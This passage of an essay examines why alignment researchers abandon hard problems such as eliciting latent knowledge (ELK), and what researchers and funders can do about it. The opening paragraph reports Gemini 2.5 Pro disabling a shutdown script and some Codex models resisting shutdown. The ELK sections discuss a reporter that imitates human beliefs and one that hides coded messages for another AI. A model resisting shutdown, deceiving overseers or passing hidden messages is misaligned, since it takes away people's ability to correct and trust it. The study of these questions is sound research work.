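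The direct work also remained relevant. In 2025 Nanda's team investigated why Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, a small real case of the problem MIRI had described ten years earlier. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown came first, it always complied. Google DeepMind notes that when another group, Palisade, gave the same instruction to some of OpenAI's Codex models, those models still occasionally resisted.

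## What individual researchers can do

A researcher who drops ELK for something easier may have changed the question without noticing, seen no way to begin, or found the work unpleasant. Each cause needs a different remedy. Listing assumptions can reveal a change of question but won't make the work more pleasant, and a technique for getting started won't help someone who doesn't know what to do. Almost no one has tested these remedies on scientists choosing their own problems, and the best evidence concerns people who already knew what to do and needed help doing it.

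### Noticing a change of question

The routine that Raymond Arnold teaches with *Baba Is You* also works for research plans. The researcher lists everything that must be true for the plan to succeed, estimates the probability of each, and checks those estimates as results come in. If a step depends on something unfamiliar, Arnold suggests writing down two or three guesses about it rather than trying to list every possibility.

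Multiplying the probabilities of a plan's assumptions often shows that the plan is less likely to work than it seemed. A plan that depends on five independent assumptions, each 70% likely, has about a 17% chance of working. One person who tried the puzzle exercise wrote down a figure of about 10%, which pushed them to look for a different approach.

Researchers can also use the forecasts to learn how far to trust their own judgment. If someone makes ten independent forecasts at 70% and only three come true, they are very probably overconfident, because a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about 1% of the time. Forecasts about ELK are hard to score, because nobody may ever learn whether an honest reporter is easier to train than a human simulator in a superhuman system. But the researcher can still forecast whether a colleague will find a flaw in the proposal by Friday.

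Arnold admits in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* that this approach has not yet produced a result that clearly shows it helps. Arnold became good at a forecasting quiz within a couple of hours, but the skill didn't carry over very well to questions Arnold cared about, so researchers should probably practise on their own projects rather than on trivia. Arnold has more hope for people who ask what they would do if their central assumption were false. Someone with no answer has a strong motive to keep believing that assumption.

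Working backwards from the goal is another check. Someone who starts from the available tools might think that, since interpretability researchers can find features in a network, it would be good to find some in the vault's predictor. Starting from the goal, the reasoning goes more like this:

1. We want to be able to believe the reporter when it says the diamond is safe.
2. For that, we need evidence that training has produced the translator and not the human simulator.
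3. Scores on easy cases can't supply this evidence, so we need some other property that only the translator has.
4. We must be able to detect that property without already knowing whether the diamond is safe.

The search for features is worth doing if it might reveal such a property, and the researcher now knows what to look for. The evidence for this habit is mostly Arnold's experience with puzzles. Another player of the game pointed out that the start and the goal both help to identify a missing step only when it is the only one missing. When two are missing, the player doesn't know what the position between them looks like, so each step has only one end to guide the search. ELK is probably missing more than one step.

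Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, had a blunter method. In a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*, he recalled asking the chemists he ate lunch with what the important problems in their field were. Later he asked which important problems they were working on, and then why they were at Bell Labs if their work was neither important nor likely to become so. After that he had to find other people to eat with. Months later, one of the chemists told him that he had thought about the question all summer and that doing so had been worthwhile, although he hadn't changed his research. The chemist soon became head of his department. This is very thin evidence that the question helped him, since ambition could explain both why he took it seriously and why he was promoted.

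Wentworth's *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022) ranks tackling these "Hamming problems" as probably the most important advice for additional alignment researchers. But Wentworth mostly expects people who aren't already convinced to learn it the hard way, so asking them the question may not do much. Asking also doesn't settle which problem is important. When Wentworth complained that researchers look for clever ways to avoid hard things, one commenter argued that people worried about badly specified goals should count helping others specify better ones as a hard thing worth doing.

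People often leave out Hamming's condition that a problem is important only if someone has a way to attack it. He said that time travel, teleportation and antigravity weren't important problems for this reason, and that he and his colleagues didn't work on them. A commenter on *Focus on the Hardest Part First* similarly takes Hamming to mean that it does no good to think all the time about important problems you can't solve. By this standard, ELK is an important problem only for someone who has a way to attack it. But a researcher who has never looked for a way can use the condition as an excuse, so it should apply only after a serious search.

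### Avoiding the need to succeed first time

In *Alignment is not all you need*, Dmitry Vaintrob thinks that if planning everything in advance is so hard even in a small puzzle, people should avoid situations in which a complicated plan has to work at the first attempt. Vaintrob objects to the lesson some people drew from the puzzle exercise, that alignment researchers should get better at such planning. Vaintrob recalls a childhood fairy tale in which a woman despairs because the axe hanging in her cottage might one day fall on a son she hasn't had yet, when the sensible thing is to take down the axe.

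Vaintrob would also give up on any future in which researchers learn nothing new before the decisive step, because success there is "basically impossible", at least without superhuman help. Planning the whole route to safe AGI now could even cause its own streetlight effect, since the planner can use only what people already know. Vaintrob would rather researchers form several rough pictures of the future and do good research that fills in the gaps, even if they can't say exactly how it will save the world.

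Arnold replied that real plans won't cover every step, but researchers should still have a clear account of how their work fits into something that solves the hard parts. Arnold tries to reason both back from the key problems and forward through nearer goals that give reasonable feedback. Vaintrob largely agreed.

Vaintrob's advice is sound for most of the work on ELK. A researcher can attack a proposal on paper or try it on a weak model, and the first idea doesn't have to be right. But one researcher alone can't remove the danger that somebody will have to trust a superhuman system before anyone can check it, because that depends on what companies build and how quickly. Filling in gaps on the map could also be either useful exploration or retreat, so a researcher who follows this advice still needs to ask what finding would show that the work has no bearing on ELK.

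### Finding a first step

In *Exercise*, the instructions for the puzzle task, Arnold worries that many newcomers to alignment think they can't make progress on theoretical questions. They end up working on interpretability or testing models because that work at least gives them feedback. They may be willing to work on ELK and just need something to do on the first day.

Paul Christiano's game of proposals and counterexamples supplies this by dividing the work into small tasks. Each time the "breaker" finds a counterexample, the "builder" changes the proposal to deal with it. One person can play both parts. On ELK, a few rounds might go like this:

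| The builder's proposal | Why it might work | The breaker's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Train the reporter on easy cases that people can check | The translator gets them right | The human simulator gets them right too |
| Also favour the simplest reporter | The simulator needs a model of what people believe, while the translator only has to read what the predictor has already worked out | The predictor's picture of the world may be so foreign that translating it is more complicated than modelling a person |
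| Also favour the reporter that needs the least computation | Working out what a person would conclude from the footage may take many steps | The simulator may use shortcuts, while the translator may have to search an enormous model for the diamond |
| Check how the reporter reaches its answers | The two reporters work differently even when their answers match | Somebody has to recognise honest reasoning in a network that nobody fully understands |

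Christiano and colleagues discuss versions of the middle two proposals in their ELK report. The replies show that each method could fail, though not that it would in practice. That is enough to reject both if we want a method that works in the worst case. After these rounds, the builder knows that a solution must distinguish the reporters by something other than their scores, size or speed. Asking what that could be is a much better way to start the next day's work than trying to "solve ELK".

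The evidence for the method is that it gave its inventors a clearer problem, though not a solution. Nobody has compared people who use it with people who don't. The method also depends heavily on the breaker. People tend to go easy on their own ideas, so it makes sense to ask someone else to attack any proposal that survives the researcher's own attempts to break it.

tsvibt, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* (November 2025), tells people to play this game five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. Beginners should break five proposals, do other things for a while, then invent one or two of their own and break those too. tsvibt recommends attacking complete proposals for a safe, useful AGI, because people who look only at components won't learn to spot shell games. In the vault, for example, a team could make the reporter look easy to train by assuming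 that some other component already detects tampering.

When a proposal fails, tsvibt suggests drawing a very broad conclusion, of the form "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then arguing against it. The second step is essential because, as tsvibt says, drawing such a broad conclusion is risky, since a broad claim is more likely to be false. One of tsvibt's examples goes from finding a chess-playing AI too simple to learn much from to suspecting that nothing unlike a mind will teach us much about minds. Someone who stopped there might reject ARC's grid without asking whether checking reasons works on it.

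tsvibt spent about a decade on the problem and has mentored others, "with unknown success", and openly gives the advice without evidence. It includes not reading very much more, because the alignment literature contains no answers and not even a reliable list of the questions. This seems to conflict with another common suggestion, which is to study many technical subjects so as to have more methods to try. But tsvibt is talking about writing on alignment, and a researcher can read less of that and more statistics.

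Broad study appeals to someone who is avoiding ELK, because textbooks have exercises with answers. It can easily become the entrenchment that Dörner and Güss saw in the managers who spent half their time collecting information. One safeguard is to study with a specific question in mind. For example, the translator and the human simulator fit the same training data, and statisticians have long studied when data can distinguish between two models. A researcher could spend two weeks on that subject, aiming to produce either a new proposal or a reason why the statistical methods don't apply. There is no direct evidence that this works better than reading without a question, but it at least gives the researcher a set time to stop.

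### Starting work that feels unpleasant

An if-then plan names a situation and an action to take when it comes up. For example, someone who wants to finish a writing project might decide that whenever they sit down at their computer, they will immediately continue with the manuscript (Gollwitzer, 2015, *Setting One's Mind on Action*). *Planning Goal Striving* (Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2011) says the plan links the situation to the action so strongly that the situation itself triggers the action. This might help with avoidance, because the researcher doesn't have to decide each morning whether to face ELK.

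Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of if-then plans, with over 8,000 participants, in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006). The average effect was 0.65 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the typical person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one.

A 2024 analysis by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer covered 642 tests of planning. Silicon Canals reports that effect sizes ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the type of outcome. At 0.27, the typical planner does better than only about 61% of people who didn't plan. Plans worked better when they had an explicit if-then form, and when people rehearsed them and were highly motivated. Reviews of a single area, such as exercise, are often more cautious.

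This is much stronger evidence than we have for any of the other remedies, but it covers everyday academic, health and social goals, which people usually know how to pursue. A researcher can't carry out the plan "if it is nine o'clock, then I will solve ELK" because it doesn't include a first step. They have to find that step some other way before they can make a usable plan, such as "if it is nine o'clock, then I will write down one proposal and try to break it until eleven". Plans may also do little for a researcher who has privately concluded that ELK is hopeless, since plans work best for people who strongly want to reach the goal.

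Researchers can also make the work less unpleasant. tsvibt warns that the hard problems bring less funding, mentorship and company, and suggests balancing them with some work that other people recognise more easily. In tsvibt's experience, people often make unnecessary sacrifices when they could have been happier and more productive. A researcher who spends three mornings a week on ELK for two years will get more done on it than one who works on it every waking hour and quits after a few months.

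### Whether training helps

Training may not make people better at handling ill-structured problems. *Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving* (Funke, 1995) describes a test of this in Dörner's study of the mayors of Lohhausen. Some mayors were trained in general strategy, others received training that included tactical advice, and a control group received neither. The trained mayors thought their sessions had helped, but the three groups governed the town equally well.

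The study included only 48 mayors. If the groups were about equal in size, it could reliably have detected only a very large effect of roughly one standard deviation, so it may have missed smaller benefits. But it does show that people can be pleased with training that makes no measurable difference, so participants' praise for a workshop on research skills doesn't establish that it worked.

Kretzschmar and Süß, in *A study on the training of complex problem solving competence*, tried practice instead of instruction, because earlier attempts to teach general strategies directly had achieved little. Students in the training group spent about six and a half hours over a week on five simulations, including a publishing house, a power station and a clothing factory, without hints or feedback. They and an untrained control group then each managed a simulated forestry business for 50 simulated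 months. The analysis covered 110 students.

| Result in the forestry simulation | Training group | Control group | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how the forest worked (0–11) | 5.91 | 4.89 | 0.55 |
| Success in running the business (0–100) | 58.36 | 57.14 | 0.05 |

The trained students learned more about the new problem but were no better at solving it. The results are consistent with anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 10, so a modest benefit is still possible. The trained students were better at reasoning to begin with, although adjusting for this didn't change the result. Of the 159 students who signed up, 49 didn't complete the study, and weaker students were more likely to leave.

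For ELK, learning how an unfamiliar problem works might be valuable in itself, since that is where researchers are stuck. But the students could experiment on their simulated forest and see what happened. Nobody has shown that practice on simulations helps people with a problem that gives no such feedback.

In *Scaffolding Students' Problem-Solving Processes in an Ill-Structured Task*, Xun Ge and Susan Land (2003) gave undergraduates a design problem with no single right answer. Students who also received a list of questions prompting them to define the problem, justify their solution and consider its weaknesses wrote significantly better answers than those who didn't. However, the researchers graded the answers on much the same things the questions covered, so students with the list partly knew what would earn marks. A researcher can use the same kind of prompt by writing down the assumptions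 behind a plan, which takes very little effort.

### A week on ELK

Suppose Carol, the newcomer who retreated from sensor tampering, spends another week on ELK. She plans to find the part of the predictor that tracks the diamond and read the answer from it.

On Monday, Carol lists what the plan requires. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the predictor has a reasonably compact record of the diamond's location, a 50% chance that she could find it using easy cases, and a 40% chance that the same record stays accurate when someone tampers with the camera. If each figure assumes that the earlier requirements are met, the plan has a 16% chance of working. The third requirement is the weakest, and she hadn't written it down until now. She also sees a 70% chance that she will break the plan herself by Wednesday, and a 60% chance that a colleague will find a flaw she has missed.

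On Tuesday, she follows her if-then plan, which is to write out one proposal when she sits down after breakfast and spend two hours trying to break it. Today's proposal is her original plan. She soon sees that in easy cases the diamond is on the screen exactly when it is in the vault, so the record she finds could be about the screen rather than the vault. In the afternoon she works on something with a deadline.

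**Wednesday**

Carol now proposes finding two records that agree in all the easy cases and raising an alarm whenever they disagree. But they might also disagree because a moth has landed on the lens.

On Thursday, a colleague plays the breaker and points out that a clever enough plan could alter the usual causes of both records at once, so that they never disagree. Carol then works backwards from a reporter she could trust and writes down the broad claim that no method of this kind can work unless it can recognise tampering by what caused the footage. She spends an hour arguing against it.

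On Friday, she scores her two forecasts, both of which came true, and writes half a page on what has changed since Monday. She has no solution, but she has dropped a plan she might have followed for months and has a narrower question for next week.

Many weeks will go worse than this, so Carol needs a rule for stopping, and she should write it before she begins. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that progress on ELK is within her reach and that, if it is, she has a 30% chance of making some in any given month. A month counts as empty if she has neither narrowed the question nor found a proposal that survives a colleague's attack. After n empty months, her chance of making progress in the next one is

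0.3 × (0.2 × 0.7ⁿ) / (0.2 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.8)

Her chance of making progress on ELK in a given month starts at 6% and falls to 4.5% after one month without progress, 3.3% after two and 2.4% after three. Suppose her other project has a 50% chance of a useful result each month, and she values progress on ELK 20 times as much. ELK is then the better choice as long as her chance of progress is above 2.5%, so she should stop after three months without progress. If she values it 50 times as much, she should stop after six.

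Carol could adjust these guesses to justify whatever she felt like doing, so she should show them to somebody at the start and change them only for reasons she can explain. She should also decide on the agreed date, not on the afternoon after a rejection, and ask herself what she would advise an equally stuck colleague. The decision to stop can also be an if-then plan. Silicon Canals reports that Gollwitzer and Sheeran found such plans helped people abandon a course of action that wasn't working.

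If she stops, tsvibt advises saying plainly that the sacrifice was too great, rather than taking a related job and persuading herself that it addresses the hard part. She should also note what would bring her back, such as a way to tell from a network's workings what caused the footage.

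## What funders and institutions can do

Carol's stopping rule allows three to six months on ELK, but whether she can afford to spend that long depends on who funds her. If selection mostly determines which problems alignment researchers work on, as Wentworth believes, funders can change the field's direction more than advice to researchers can. They can fund people for longer, state a problem so that more people can start on it, recruit different people, or change what reviewers ask. The best evidence comes from biology and concerns longer grants that allow more room for failure.

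### Grants that tolerate early failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance. They funded him anyway and advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it, and within four years he had strong evidence that it worked. When he applied for renewal, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the techniques that resulted.

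His NIH funding would have ended if the gamble had failed, so most scientists in his position might sensibly have taken the advice. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared standard NIH grants with appointments by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, to test whether a more forgiving funder gets more of this kind of work.

| | Standard NIH grant | Howard Hughes appointment |
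|---|---|---|
| Length | Often three years | Usually five years, typically renewed at least once |
| What it pays for | A particular project | A person, who can change projects |
| First review | As strict as any other | Fairly lenient |
| If the funder doesn't renew | The money stops | Funding tapers off over two years |
| Feedback | Some, of uneven quality | Detailed, from eminent scientists |

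The institute became less lenient over time, ending about 16% of appointments after the first term and 28% of the remaining ones after the second. Scientists with more publications were more likely to be renewed at the second review, but not at the first.

Howard Hughes picks people who are already doing very well, so comparing them with the average NIH grantee would be useless. Azoulay and colleagues took 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields, who still needed grants from elsewhere, especially the NIH. The comparison had four steps:

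1. They estimated each scientist's chance of an appointment from such things as gender, NIH funding and highly cited papers from the scientist's own laboratory.
2. They dropped 4 appointees whose records had no match among the prizewinners, and 45 prizewinners who had almost no chance of an appointment.
3. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the appointees.
4. They compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, so that lasting differences in talent would cancel out.

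The appointments raised the number of papers by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. Appointees also published about 35% more "flops", papers that ranked lower for citations than anything they had written before. The flops make it less likely that the institute had simply picked people who were about to succeed. Appointees also changed subjects more, with about 10% less overlap between the keywords on their earlier and later papers.

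The two groups did about equally well for the first three years, and their results diverged only after four or five. A funder who judged the programme by its third year would have concluded that it had no effect.

However, the institute did not choose people by lottery, and its panel may be good at spotting scientists who are about to try something new. Appointees also had a lot more money and published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH funding. We can't tell whether the length of the appointment, the freedom, the feedback or the money made the difference. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to less exceptional scientists. They also cite similar associations in business, where companies that gave the heads of their research laboratories more long-term pay produced more heavily cited patents, and start-ups with more failure-tolerant investors were more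 innovative.

Measuring success by citations has a further problem in alignment. If most of the field works on tractable problems, papers on those problems will get most of the citations, and Wentworth's Bob would count as a great success in a similar study.

Longer grants would keep more people on hard problems. In the simple selection model, where a fifth of the people working on hard problems stay on each year, guaranteeing three years of funding to everyone who starts would raise the share of the field working on them from 20% to 39%. Many of the extra people, however, would be like Alice, who had correctly seen that she wasn't making progress. Funding the person rather than the project lets Alice try another approach to ELK without losing her income, but it also lets her move to something easier without telling anybody. The stricter second review is therefore as important as the lenient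 first one, and alignment funders would have to decide what to assess in it.

### The ELK prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ideas about how to train an honest reporter, in a contest that followed its game of proposals and counterexamples. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, once ARC had posted a counterexample, every later entry had to deal with it too. An entry could win without solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), as long as it got past all the counterexamples listed so far.

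Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 first-round proposals from 25 people, 8 of whom shared $70,000. By the end, the contest had received 197 proposals. The center's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

One winning idea starts with a robber who puts a screen in front of the vault's camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond still in it. The robber tries repeatedly, putting the screen up twice as fast each time. On the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames, so a person watching sees nothing wrong. The translator's answers barely change between the ninth and tenth attempts, since nearly the same thing happened, but the human simulator's answer switches abruptly from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe". Developers could perhaps penalise a reporter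 whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

ARC's counterexample is a predictor that represents the world as a list of sentences. Adding "not" to one sentence barely changes the list but reverses what that sentence means, so an honest reporter's answers would have to change sharply too.

A more popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI system with some task, on the theory that the truth is useful. But the reporter could use its choice of words to send the second system a coded message. If training rules that out, the reporter could still hide the message in answers to questions people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

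The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, and several contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and they were more alike than it had expected. About 90% of the entries fell into a few families of ideas, and ARC had a counterexample to each family.

The prize therefore produced no solution, but it got many people to work on the question Carol turned away from. One participant, who wasn't eligible for the money, spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals good enough for a $15,000 prize. They didn't think these were real progress on alignment, but they had come to understand ELK well enough to criticise it. ARC also paid for proposals that failed in useful ways, since it could already break the winning ideas when it announced them. Alice could have submitted something from her months on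 ELK.

An earlier contest, which had the much looser aim of encouraging better work on alignment, faded away. Alignment Forum's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* records 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds, and lists a lack of prestige and the demands on the organisers' time as obstacles. ARC offered far more money to a larger field, so its clearer question may not explain the difference. A prize of a few thousand dollars pays for a few weeks of work, and the ELK results don't show how many entrants were still working on the problem a year later.

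Publishing a well-formed problem can also lead researchers away from the harder question it was meant to represent. If Soares is right that the main danger is a sudden leap in AI ability, all 197 entries may have addressed a problem that leaves out that danger. The similarity among the entries may mean that people have found most of the obvious approaches, or only that everyone started from the same ARC report.

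Benchmarks are usually beaten without the underlying problem being solved. The ELK contest avoided this because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) looked for a new way to break each idea that passed. If the list of counterexamples had been fixed, somebody would have beaten it, and the field might have recorded ELK as solved. Changing the test made the judging less consistent, and ARC admits to many fuzzy judgement calls and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. A funder who wants to publish a problem like this should budget for people to keep attacking the answers, which may cost more than the prizes.

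### Many small bets and one large one

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took a broader approach with the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025 with companies, charities and other governments. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, which the institute published in February 2026, announced that the fund had grown to £27 million. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 of the applications and funded 60. The average grant was therefore about £450,000.

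OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, argues in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that if the main current methods don't scale as expected, the field will need foundational outside work that is "uncorrelated" with them. Soares similarly wishes for a hundred unrelated plans.

One of the funded projects bears directly on the vault problem. Current training methods produce capable models, but it is hard to predict which of several possible solutions training will reach. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They will test whether this lets them steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. The human simulator could well be one of those simpler solutions. One clear way the project could fail is by making training more predictable but no easier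 to steer.

Another project, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, uses the theory of incentives and information to study questions about AI, including how a system's behaviour adapts to its users over time and what changes if designers make it forget. This may be very useful for systems that people can already control. Its relevance to takeover depends on whether a superhuman system would still respond to rules designed by people, and it is harder to name a finding that would settle that.

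The UK AI Security Institute judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and team ability. These are reasonable criteria for spending public money, but two of them favour Bob. Alice can't show that a solution to ELK is feasible, since nobody knows whether it is. The institute also helped shortlisted applicants sharpen their "theory of change", their account of how the work would lead to the goal. That makes people think about how their results would contribute to it, although it may also teach them to make a weak connection sound convincing.

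It is too early to judge the projects. The UK AI Security Institute had promised a second round of funding for summer 2026, but by August the institute's *The Alignment Project* said applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. If the Howard Hughes results are any guide, a single round of funding may end before the most ambitious projects have anything to show.

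Some of the institute's alignment team have since founded a nonprofit called Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. It aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, working on several theoretical approaches at once and using AI to speed them up. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported that the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving promised Resolution $160 million in July 2026.

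Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the money is for progress, or for evidence of obstacles that show why alignment is hard, so failure of that kind is explicitly acceptable. Of the total, $108 million is a base and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. The last third therefore depends on how the organisation grows, whereas the strict second review at Howard Hughes depended on what people had produced.

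Resolution chose to stay outside the AI companies partly because it believes most of their safety research has narrowed to too few bets. It worries that its own research could narrow in the same way, and plans to give each research director considerable independence. But all its bets would still suffer if its only funder lost interest. It also doesn't plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, and it warns that it may compete with other new groups for experienced researchers, who are already scarce. Large grants can therefore move the same experts between organisations without changing Alice and Carol's situation.

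### Recruiting physicists and giving them their own venues

Wentworth would change who enters the field. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he blames the retreat to easier problems on recruiting through university effective altruism clubs. These mostly attract ordinary science and engineering students, who in his view lack the skill to see where to start on the hard problems. He thinks this takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, though not the degree, which he doesn't have himself. He has tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

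His evidence is that physicists who understand the hard parts tend to see ways to approach them immediately, and that people at ILIAD mostly did too. But people who go to a conference on alignment theory have usually found some theory to work on. Physicists who looked at ELK and saw no way to start would have stayed at home. Wentworth describes the same selection effect in the rest of the field, and here it may make physicists look better than they are.

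An approach that a researcher finds quickly is not necessarily a good one. A physicist may recognise a familiar kind of equation and start on the part of the problem it fits, even if another part matters more, much as Akerlof fears economists do with precise models. One reviewer of Wentworth's post said he was wrong about the technical background of participants in the MATS training programme, and found "recruit smarter people to the field" an uninteresting remedy.

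A funder could test the proposal cheaply by giving the ELK report to 50 physics postdocs and 50 people with equally long experience in machine learning or statistics, and paying each for two weeks' work. Judges who didn't know who wrote each response could then count how many proposed solutions from each group survived the known counterexamples. The test would cover only the first two weeks of work, but Wentworth's claim is mainly about whether people see a way to begin.

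Refine, an incubator that the alignment company Conjecture hosted in 2022, paid people for three months to develop conceptual approaches to alignment and find funding for them. It looked for new ideas more than for particular training. Alice needed about three months to find out that she was making no progress, so a programme of this length can help people begin but can't support them through the years that follow.

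Wentworth also wants the newcomers to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, with more venues like ILIAD, so that they copy people who are working on the hard problems. This makes some sense, because if half of all newcomers choose their work by looking at what others are doing, it matters a great deal whom they see.

Not everyone at ILIAD wanted the role. One organiser thought theoretical work was neglected and possibly crucial, but called blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly and feared they would make theory harder to defend. Another researcher, who also disagrees with much of the mainstream, warned against settling into the role of an outsider who has interesting ideas but makes no real progress. This researcher thought that turning an idea into an experiment that convinces other people is one of the main ways to find out whether the idea is any good. Someone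 else in the same discussion replied that theorists had explained the main obstacles to tens or hundreds of newcomers, and nearly all of them then ignored those obstacles. A person with that experience may see more contact with the mainstream as a waste of time.

The danger grows when a funder keeps a group separate and also funds it patiently. A group with ten years of money, its own conference and no agreed test could be wrong for all ten. Resolution offers a partial answer, which is to stay separate from the companies but not from experiments. Its theories will describe simplified systems, so even a correct proof may not apply to real ones, and experiments on present models may not apply to later ones. If work has to pass both proof and experiment, it has two chances to fail before anyone relies on it.

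### Checking that it is the right problem

Policy analysts have developed formal methods for structuring a problem before anyone tries to solve it. In *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, Dunn calls solving the wrong problem a "Type III error", by analogy with Type I errors (false positives) and Type II errors (false negatives) in statistics.

Dunn's example is an office building where people complained about waiting for the lifts. Engineers proposed more lifts, faster lifts or a computer to control them, all of which cost too much. Then a junior employee suggested putting mirrors in the lobbies. People looked at themselves and each other, the wait seemed shorter, and the complaints stopped. He concludes that the real problem was boredom.

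Installing mirrors stopped the complaints about slow lifts but left the lifts as slow as before. That is fine if the complaints were the problem. The example is slightly alarming for alignment, because a company that trains its model until the evaluators stop objecting may also have removed only the objections. Someone has to decide which outcome counts before anyone can judge which formulation of the problem was right.

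Dunn recommends collecting rival formulations of a problem from people who disagree, to avoid settling on one too soon. The analyst asks each person to name someone who agrees with them and someone who doesn't, contacts those people, and continues until no new names come up. The analyst then counts the new ideas each person adds. The total usually stops rising after 15 to 25 people.

Dunn applied the counting step to reports by 38 US state officials on whether the 55 mph speed limit saved lives. The reports gave 718 explanations for changes in road deaths, 109 of them distinct, and no new ones appeared after the 22nd official. Some were economic, such as unemployment and the price of oil. A statistical model that included these factors explained over 80% of the variation in deaths, while the speed limit explained about 15%. Dunn concluded that the limit did relatively little, but a share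 of variation doesn't directly measure how many lives a law saved.

Before writing a call for proposals, an alignment funder could do the same by asking Wentworth, Soares, Shah and the people they most disagree with what would make a superhuman system dangerous. That would cost little and might have shown ARC's entrants other ways to see the problem. However, the curve also flattens when everybody has read the same things, as the ELK contest suggests. Dunn thinks a rarely mentioned explanation tends to be more informative than a popular one, so the unusual tenth of the ELK entries might be worth rereading.

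The highway analysts could check their 109 explanations against a count of deaths. Alignment researchers have no similar data on AI takeover, so they can use this method to add to their list of formulations but not to determine which is right. Dunn admits that even in public policy, little research has tested whether such methods work, and that the results so far conflict.

### Reviews that ask what a result is for

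Funders can build the test for retreat into their reviews. They should also ask who will look for evidence against the project, and by when. This question matters most, because applicants soon learn to write good answers to the test itself. A funder could set aside 5% of each grant, or £22,500 of an average Alignment Project grant, to pay an outsider to look for evidence against the project. At renewal, it could follow the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which asks for only five papers and a short plan, and accept a clearly explained dead end as one of the five. Alice would then have a reason to write up what she learned about ELK, and the next person would not have to spend months relearning it.

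Nobody has compared reviews like these with ordinary ones, and the evidence for most of the other remedies is also thin:

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Best evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long grants that tolerate early failure | People leave hard problems before they have results | Azoulay and colleagues: an estimated 97% more papers in the most-cited 1% | Paying people who would be right to stop |
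| A prize for a stated problem | People see nowhere to begin | 197 entries to the ELK prize, though no solution | Everyone adopts the same mistaken formulation |
| Grants for many unrelated projects | Too many researchers depend on the same assumptions | Over 800 applications to the Alignment Project, with results still to come | Reviewers prefer whatever looks feasible |
| Recruiting at the level of a physics postdoc | Newcomers lack the skill to find a foothold | Wentworth's impressions of people he has met | Mistaking a familiar method for a foothold |
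| Separate venues | Newcomers copy the majority | ILIAD, with no comparison group | Errors last longer because no outsider objects |
| Collecting rival formulations | People solve the wrong problem | Dunn's study of road deaths | Agreement that comes from shared reading |
| Asking how a result would feed back | People change the question without noticing | None directly | Applicants learn to give good answers |
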